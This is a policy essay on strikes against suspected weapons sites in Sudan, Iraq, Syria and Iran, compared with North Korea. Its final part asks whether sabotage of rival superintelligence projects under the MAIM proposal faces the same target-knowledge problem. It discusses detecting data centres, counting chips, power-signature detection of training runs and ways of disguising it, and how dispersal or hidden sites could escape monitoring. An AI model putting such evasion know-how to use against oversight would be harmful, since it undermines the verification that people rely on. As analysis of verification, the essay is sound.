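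Jelnov and his co-authors contrast their work with an older model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, in which some attackers strike only if they think the weaker state has no usable weapon. In that model, doubt about whether the state has one can protect it. North Korea no longer needs this kind of ambiguity, since its nuclear tests have left little doubt that it can build a bomb. Its protection now comes from doubt about where the weapons are.

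## Four strikes made with imperfect target knowledge

Models can show how doubt affects a decision to attack, but not how often real attackers have been wrong or what they learned afterwards. Four attacks on suspected weapons sites offer some evidence. The United States probably misjudged what a factory in Sudan was making. In Iraq, an American-led coalition bombed for six weeks without knowing about most of the nuclear programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor a few months after intelligence agencies identified it. In Iran, Israel and the United States hit plants they knew well, but outside governments and inspectors then lost track of the uranium.

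### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier Osama bin Laden's network, al-Qaeda, had bombed two American embassies in East Africa. US officials said the factory had links to bin Laden and was making an ingredient of the nerve agent VX.

Their only physical evidence was a soil sample an agent had collected beside the plant. It tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. According to The New York Review of Books, the CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount found. An official quoted by The Independent claimed "high confidence" that the plant produced the chemical and said the United States had seen no commercial products from it.

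Reporters reached the ruins within hours, and it soon became clear that the factory had been making medicines, which contradicted the remark about commercial products. The soil sample was harder to judge because the government published so little about it. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that the agent had supposedly collected it two months before the attack and that the analysis came a month later. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that such a sample could show only that EMPTA had been there months earlier. Chemists working for the factory's owner later tested material from the site and found no EMPTA, but a negative result after a fire and a delay of weeks isn't decisive either.

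The White House continued to defend the strike. In April 2000, after reading that the CIA had disciplined staff for mistakenly targeting the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Bill Clinton asked whether the agency had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) sent the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, a draft reply in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, calling the strike "the right thing to do" and the intelligence "incomplete, but persuasive".

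The draft also shows that the agencies relied partly on the soil sample to infer that al-Shifa belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which oversaw the country's chemical weapons work. They then inferred a connection with bin Laden partly from his funding of the corporation. If the sample was misleading, it weakened the claims about chemical weapons, the plant's ownership and bin Laden.

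Some separate evidence linked the factory to bin Laden. A defector who had managed bin Laden's money said bin Laden had invested in it, and its manager lived in a house bin Laden had once used. But the agencies did not know that the factory had a new owner, the businessman Salah Idris. After the strike, some sources called Idris a front man for bin Laden and a few denied any link. In 1999 the US government released Idris's frozen assets rather than defend the freeze in court.

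American officials may also have correctly identified the activity but misjudged its location. Later testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, pointed to Hilat Koko, a compound a few miles away. The New York Review of Books took this to mean that the missiles might have hit the wrong target.

On the public evidence, al-Shifa was probably a false alarm. The strike made it harder to be sure by wrecking the building, and the United States then opposed the UN investigation that Sudan had asked for. At Kumchang-ri, the other suspected site in the news that month, inspectors settled the main question by walking through the tunnels.

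### Iraq, 1991: the sites that were not on the list

When the coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's official study of the air war. The number had reportedly grown to eight by the time the war ended six weeks later. Inspectors then found more than 20 sites and classed 16 of them as main facilities.

The coalition did well against the targets it knew about. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that, according to wartime assessments, the coalition had destroyed 16 of the 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites on its list, or 76 per cent. But if only eight of 20 nuclear sites were on the list, destroying all eight would have eliminated 40 per cent of the programme's sites, plus any others that aircraft hit for different reasons. The Air Force study concluded that the bombing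 had done little more than inconvenience Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon.

The coalition had seen some of the missed sites but misidentified them. Iraq was producing centrifuges at Furat, near Baghdad. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams told reporters that aircraft had not bombed Furat because planners thought it was "a general industrial facility". Analysts later had the same difficulty with Kangson.

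Williams said that the coalition had attacked and "neutralized" another site, the weapons laboratory at Al Atheer. But senior Pentagon officials said intelligence failures and bad weather had kept the coalition from knocking out either site, according to a New York Times story that the Los Angeles paper cited. Enough of Al Atheer survived for IAEA inspectors to supervise its demolition in 1992.

Other sites escaped notice because nobody was looking for the technology they used. Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

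The coalition learned most of what its bombing had missed through the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to declare its programme and admit inspectors with unusual powers. Even then, Iraq hid a good deal for years. The terms also let the IAEA account for the highly enriched uranium in Iraq's reactor fuel, some of which Iraqi workers had moved to another site during the air raids. The agency removed the last of it from Iraq in 1994.

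### Iraq, 1991: the Scud hunt

The coalition knew that Iraq had mobile Scud launchers and roughly which deserts they were in, and it controlled the airspace above them. Iraq still fired 88 Scuds, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

The Air Force study counted almost 1,500 strikes on targets connected with the missiles. Only about 15 per cent were aimed at mobile launchers, and the rest at fixed launch sites, factories and possible hiding places such as road bridges. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The study could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Some of the claimed kills were decoys, and others were tanker lorries that looked like launchers on radar and infrared screens.

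Crews often could not find a launcher even after seeing it fire. Aircraft on patrol saw 42 launches, but their crews located the launcher well enough to drop bombs in only eight cases. In the other 34, they could not pick out the vehicle in the dark before it drove off.

The hunt may have reduced Iraq's launch rate, which fell from about five missiles a day in the first ten days to roughly one a day for most of the rest of the war, possibly because crews were spending more time in hiding. That reduction helped a coalition facing conventional warheads. But a disarming strike against nuclear missiles would have to destroy the launchers before they fired, so those 42 sightings would all have come too late.

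### Syria, 2007

The strike on the reactor in the Syrian desert came closest of these cases to complete success, although American intelligence took about six years to work out what the site was. The table is based on *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, an April 2008 transcript that describes the stages of that work.

| Date | What American agencies knew |
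|---|---|
| 2001 | North Korean nuclear organisations were working with senior Syrians, probably since about 1997 |
| 2003 | The work was probably nuclear and probably in Syria, but they did not know where |
| 2005 | There was a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region in the east |
| 2005–2006 | A large unidentified building stood near the Euphrates, at a place they called al Kibar |
| Spring 2007 | The building was a nuclear reactor |

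The agencies had found the building by searching satellite pictures of the region, but its exterior was already complete and they could learn almost nothing from it. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide a shape that resembled the reactor at Yongbyon. The building had no large electricity supply, ventilation plant or cooling tower to reveal its purpose. Pipes carried water from the river up a canyon to an underground tank.

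Dozens of photographs taken on the ground and inside the building settled the question. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and a pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods like the one at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with the satellite pictures to make sure they showed the same building. The officials would not reveal who took the photographs. Without them, analysts might well not have been sure that the building held a reactor until after Syria had started it.

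The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but, at the time of the strike, only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They also told the president that it was for a weapons programme, because they could think of no other use for it. Their confidence in this was low because they had found no plant to extract the plutonium and no work on a bomb.

Israeli aircraft bombed the building on 6 September 2007, when it was weeks or possibly months from operating and held no fuel. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "damaged beyond repair". American officials had considered diplomacy backed by a threat of force. They said Israel had neither asked for nor received their approval.

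Israel needed to know about only one building in Syria, a reactor that was above ground, could not move, and was the only known source of plutonium. Israel may have missed a hidden extraction plant, but with the reactor destroyed, that plant would have had nothing to extract. In North Korea, the chance of complete success would shrink with each additional site. Syria also had no nuclear weapon with which to retaliate.

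The strike briefly let outsiders learn more about the building. On 10 October Syria blew up what was left of it, exposing the heavy concrete structures inside, which were where the photographs had suggested. By the end of the month Syria had buried the remains, and it later put a new metal building on top. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

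Even a complete list of nuclear sites inside North Korea would have left out the reactor, which North Korean engineers were helping to build abroad. The American officials considered whether its plutonium was meant for North Korea and decided that it probably was not. They thought North Korea had done the work for money.

### Iran: what the attackers knew in June 2025

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Both countries knew much more about Iran's nuclear plants than outsiders have known about North Korea's, partly because IAEA inspectors had been visiting the Iranian plants for years.

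The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, describes what happened in June 2025 to the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared. The strikes affected an unfinished reactor at Khondab and seven facilities that held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Thirteen others were unaffected.

The last of the 22 is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and agreed to let IAEA inspectors visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning and the agency cancelled the visit. Iran later told the agency that the plant had also been attacked. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

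Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium closely until the war. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. ThePrint reported that this would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA standard if enriched further. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched to up to 20 per cent and about six tonnes enriched to up to 5 per cent.

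Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs very little extra work to reach weapons grade. If Iran fed all 440.9 kilograms into centrifuges and let the waste stream fall to 20 per cent, the standard formula gives about 250 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent, for roughly 560 separative work units. Hecker saw six cascades at Yongbyon in 2010, each with about 330 machines. One cascade like these, running at the capacity his hosts claimed, could in principle process the entire Iranian stock in five months and make the first 25 kilograms in about two weeks. So a very small surviving plant would matter a great deal if Iran could still get at the uranium.

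### Iran: estimates of the damage

Most published estimates agree that the strikes wrecked the enrichment plants running in 2025, but they differ on how long the programme would take to recover. The IAEA has been unable to check any of these estimates. Iran International reported that David Albright's institute based its centrifuge count on the agency's September 2025 reports.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate |
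|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment, June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| CIA director, June 2025 | Key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| Institute for Science and International Security, in Iran International | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges destroyed or out of action, and "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three known sites |
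| IAEA, February 2026 | No estimate of the stock of uranium or centrifuges, for lack of access |

These estimates measure different things. Destroying every installed centrifuge would delay Iran for a long time if it had to replace them all, but only briefly if it had spare machines and could recover its uranium. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so even before the war the agency did not know how many spare machines existed.

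Reports conflict on how badly the Isfahan tunnels were damaged. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes the complex as "heavily damaged", while ThePrint reported that it appeared to have escaped destruction. Both could be right if bombs closed the entrances and left the chambers behind them intact. In that case the uranium would be hard to reach but probably still there.

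### Iran: the search for the uranium in 2026

After the June strikes, neither the IAEA nor American or Israeli intelligence could confirm the location or condition of Iran's cylinders of highly enriched uranium, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute. In early February 2026, satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA asked to enter and count the material, but Iran refused. The pictures could not show whether the vehicles were removing anything.

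The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Both governments said destroying its nuclear programme was a main aim, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, lists damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. One strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the power reactor at Bushehr. The agency still could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium stockpile.

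PISM noted that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said on 9 March that "more than half" of the highly enriched stock was at Isfahan. That would leave up to 220 kilograms elsewhere, enough for about five weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the June report had less detail than Grossi's interviews and did not discuss the other possible storage sites. Grossi's statement is the best public estimate, but no inspector has entered the Isfahan site since the first strikes.

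Inspectors have seen very little since then. They visited Bushehr at the start of June, and a week later Grossi told the board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). It can therefore no longer trace the uranium from its last measurement, even if it later finds some of the cylinders. Iran gave no access to any nuclear facility in the following quarter, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In the quarter to November, inspectors again saw only Bushehr.

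Each side blames the other for this. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that nothing technical prevents inspections. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim. The inspectors left because of the bombing, and Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites since. Iran had also been restricting them for four years before the war, so the strikes sped up a loss of knowledge that had already begun.

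A deal could reopen the sites, but there was little sign of one in mid-November. President Trump had said a nuclear agreement was unnecessary, and Iranian officials were rejecting proposals to send the uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

### How the cases differ from North Korea

| Case | What the attacker got wrong or did not know | Effect of the strike on later knowledge |
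|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1998 | Probably the function of the factory | Made the question harder to settle |
| Iraq, 1991 | Most nuclear sites, and where the launchers were | Little from the bombing, a great deal from the inspections that followed defeat |
| Syria, 2007 | The building's function, until a few months before the strike | Brief confirmation, then Syria buried the evidence |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Where the uranium was after the attack, and the location or status of one plant | A large loss, because inspectors could no longer visit |

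None of the four countries had nuclear weapons. Sudan and Syria did not retaliate, and Iraq and Iran retaliated with conventional missiles. The attackers could therefore tolerate missing some targets. The coalition failed to stop Iraq's Scuds and still won the war easily, and Israel and the United States could strike Iran again eight months later. If an attacker missed a few of North Korea's nuclear missiles, North Korea might fire them before the attacker could strike again.

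Iraq is the only case in which attackers learned most of what they had missed, because a defeated government had to accept inspectors. A strike on North Korea that stopped short of defeating the country would not oblige Kim Jong Un to admit them, and he would have strong reasons to hide whatever survived. The Syrian approach would work only if the whole programme still depended on one building, but North Korea has several enrichment halls, a working reactor and a stock of finished weapons.

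Iran is the closest comparison because attackers bombed known plants there without securing the material those plants had made. But inspectors had measured nearly all of Iran's most enriched uranium before the bombing began. VERTIC's upper estimates of North Korea's highly enriched uranium for the end of 2025 differ by 800 kilograms, almost twice Iran's entire stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. No inspector has ever weighed any of the North Korean uranium, and some of it is already inside weapons.

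## Whether hidden AI compute poses the same problem

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies a similar idea to artificial intelligence. It was published in March 2025, three months before Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had such AI might dominate all others, and losing control of it could endanger everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rival states to sabotage any project that gets close to building it.

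They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts against a rival that has only made progress on AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. As with nuclear sites, a saboteur would need target knowledge about AI compute, which is the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them.

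### What a saboteur would have to know

Under the proposal, a state escalates in steps. It begins by spying, moves on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and may end by bombing data centres or threatening assets unrelated to AI.

| Step | What the state has to know |
|---|---|
| Decide that a rival has gone too far | How capable the rival's AI is and how fast it is improving |
| Disrupt the project by hacking | Which computers it uses and how to get into them |
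| Bomb the project | Which buildings it uses |
| Keep it from resuming | What other chips and copies of the model the rival has |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and concludes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. One precedent it cites is American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. This example is discouraging because the programme has kept growing, though sabotage may have slowed it.

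### The objection that progress is hard to observe

Jason Ross Arnold set out this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways of learning more from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold also thinks that progress may come too fast for spies to follow and will be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can check how good a model is may also be able to steal it.

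Arnold describes two possible errors, which correspond to false alarms and missed sites. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a superintelligence project. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

If dangerous projects are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber correct identifications. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, one of which houses a project its rival would want to stop. The rival's spies have a 90 per cent chance of recognising that one and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they will suspect about six sites, about five of them harmless.

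Three RAND analysts also criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

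Hendrycks has suggested one such point, when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research entirely on their own, which he calls an intelligence recursion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting frontier AI development, doubts that a foreign government could tell when this had begun. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that models speed up research a little more with each release, so a state could approach that point in small steps that never seem to justify an attack. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often add to its abilities after training.

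MIRI also finds the proposal's argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But if a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, the threat will not be very convincing until inspections begin.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a vague red line can still work. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the exact limit.

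Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) did not create the visibility problem, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes the consequences of a mistake worse. A cyberattack that took down the American power grid would also be easier to detect than a switch from human to automated research, because everyone would notice the outage, while the switch could happen without any outward sign.

A state could avoid the circularity by threatening data centres it can already see, without knowing which ones matter. In the North Korean case, too, coercion required a shorter target list than any other aim. But this approach would threaten harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, and MIRI expects states to resist such blackmail.

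### Finding the building

A large data centre is much easier to find than a centrifuge hall. Researchers measure its size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts and its floor area at about 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant and half as much as a gaseous diffusion plant. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building.

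Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds data centres through news, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The biggest sites are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic use, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee is next at 946 megawatts, followed by Stargate in Abilene, Texas, at 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, and one floor of the new enrichment building at Yongbyon would use less than one.

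Most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, where companies have to apply for permits and often publicise what they are building. Satellite images matter more in China. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was running, partly because an image showed coloured traces of its moving cooling fans. The IAEA had similarly inferred from warm water that a reactor at Yongbyon had started. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the whole site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

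Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the leading data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so analysts could look for such a site in power grid records. But they add that methods for spotting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground projects.

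Satellite detection of data centres becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. At about 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's. Four missed sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that outsiders cannot rule out that a state has deliberately hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

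Even some large sites lack the usual signatures. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Heinonen's case against enrichment at Kangson relied partly on the absence of visible cooling units, and an analyst could make the same mistake about a data centre.

### Counting the chips

Outsiders can estimate the total number of AI chips fairly well, which they cannot do for North Korea's uranium. Kemp argued that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An observer can therefore estimate how many chips have left the factories and subtract the ones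 whose owners are known.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this method to Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

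A million chips would be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. If they were all in one place, they would draw roughly a gigawatt, and satellites would almost certainly detect the site. Many of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to companies that nobody has traced yet, so they have not necessarily been smuggled or hidden.

The chip count cannot show where the missing chips are, just as the calculations that raised questions about North Korean plutonium in 1992 could not show where any missing plutonium was. The location of a chip may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database contained 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also uncertain.

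Customs records help narrow down which country has the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, released in October 2026, that combines these records with domestic production figures. The production figures matter for China, whose site at Horinger uses Huawei's own chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate of China's compute, but argues that the government cannot know how China uses it without something like requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

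### What a data centre is doing

A picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, just as a picture of Kangson did not show what was under the roof. The chips may be training a new model or running a finished one for millions of customers (inference). Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell which company is using a site, because rental deals are often secret. It also warns that one data centre can run many jobs at once, so the largest building does not necessarily house the largest training run.

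At Kangson, the question was whether the building held centrifuges, which was unlikely to change from week to week. A data centre, by contrast, can switch from inference to training without moving any machines. Enrichment plants pose a milder version of this problem, because engineers have to rearrange the cascades to switch from making reactor fuel to making bomb material.

Access to the site would help a great deal. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the site's power supply could detect this rhythm. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective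 disguise they tried, a full day of readings still detected at least 87 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

These are good results, but the data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. A meter can show that training is under way, but not what the AI model is for or how capable it will be, which a state would need to know before deciding on sabotage.

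### What would survive a strike

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Developers save copies as they train, so they can go back to the last good one if something goes wrong. MIRI points out that they could do the same after sabotage. If they save a copy elsewhere every day, destroying the data centre sets them back by at most a day of training, plus the time it takes to find other chips.

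A country can also move enriched uranium out of a site before an attack, as Iran may have done, but it can't copy the uranium. North Korea needs more bomb material for every extra warhead, while an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing. An attacker who wanted to eliminate a model would have to find and erase every copy, including any that a rival's spies might have, and there could be any number of them.

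But a copy of a model needs chips to run on, and chips are much harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so losing New Carlisle would cost nearly $40 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. After an attack, the owner would have to get new chips from the same few suppliers, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block those supplies for months or years. For AI, the kind of critical node that Raas and Long looked for in Iran is probably the chip supply, which is much better known than any North Korean conversion plant.

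The case for sabotage therefore depends mostly on the value of delay. MIRI thinks sabotage could only slow a rival down, and that a state that expects world domination will accept some delay. Its evidence is thin. It cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which probably affected about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and its author's experience of war games in which sabotage never stopped AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only has to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

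### Dispersal and falling compute needs

The largest AI projects are becoming more conspicuous. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has about that much computing power today, only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The record for power use has doubled every ten months.

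Meanwhile, it takes less and less equipment to reach a given level of ability. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to better algorithms, which need fewer computations, and better chips, which do more computations in less space. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, work that takes 130 megawatts on 100,000 H100s will take about 12 megawatts after five years. That is close to the limit of satellite detection, even without progress in algorithms.

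Koopmanschap and Barten also expect developers to get better at training a model across several sites linked by slow connections, which would reduce the need for one enormous building. Arnold thinks this is a serious gap in the proposal. He notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on future AI-assisted inspections to deal with decentralised development, and that those tools may not exist in time.

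Whether a hidden site matters depends on what the watching state fears. If it fears that a rival will pull far ahead of everyone else, it should watch the largest projects, which satellites can find. Running thousands of automated researchers would probably also take a great deal of compute. If it fears a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, the compute needed will shrink every year until almost any large organisation could have enough. Its target list would then be incomplete, as lists of North Korean sites are, because too many ordinary buildings could be the right one.

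RAND researchers have since proposed making AI infrastructure more resilient instead of threatening to sabotage it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when both sides were safer because neither could win by striking first. Mazarr suggests that the United States should conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. He also wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI programmes, which would become much harder if China followed the same advice. North Korea's dispersed and hidden missiles probably make an attack less tempting, but they also make any agreement about them very difficult to verify.

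### What verification researchers think they could detect

Most research on detecting AI compute is about verifying agreements, not choosing targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of confirming that a state uses its declared compute as it claims from the task of confirming that it has no large undeclared compute. These correspond to the IAEA's checks for correctness and completeness. The study covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

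It describes six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that monitor the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The researchers think that states could eventually verify an agreement with high confidence, because someone who got past one check would still face the others. But they expect the three technical methods to remain beatable until after substantial further research, and some of the devices do not exist yet. States could start fairly soon on the methods that rely on people, although nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart likewise rate human intelligence as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

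Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on chips already under supervision than on finding hidden ones. As compute needs fall, the researchers expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while supervision of known sites keeps working because inspectors can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Finding hidden sites was also the difficulty in North Korea under the Agreed Framework.

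A country with a large AI industry might be easier to search than North Korea, because thousands of people design, build and run its data centres and some of them may talk. But fewer people would know about a smaller project.

### No equivalent of a bomb's worth of material

Using the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per weapon, an analyst can convert an estimate of missing highly enriched uranium into a rough number of bombs. There is no agreed figure of this kind for AI. West Point's Modern War Institute lists "threshold observability" among the main differences between the nuclear and AI revolutions, because rivals may not recognise the critical point before superintelligence arrives.

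Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above a certain number of arithmetic operations, but the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The table shows how long a data centre would take to reach each limit, assuming its chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical maximum speed.

| Proposed limit, in operations | Number of proposals | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 100,000 |
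|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1.5 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 4 years | 5 months |

A site at the edge of what satellites can detect could therefore exceed the strictest limit in a weekend, so missing even one would matter a great deal. The same site would need until 2030 to exceed the loosest limit, so missing several for a year or two would be tolerable, as long as the sites were not working together.

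Any fixed limit would also go out of date, because the number of operations needed for a dangerous AI model falls as algorithms improve. People outside the leading laboratories may not know by how much. The amount of uranium in a bomb, by contrast, depends on physics and the designer's skill, and has not changed much in decades. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily. MIRI acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the same chips are also used for harmless work.
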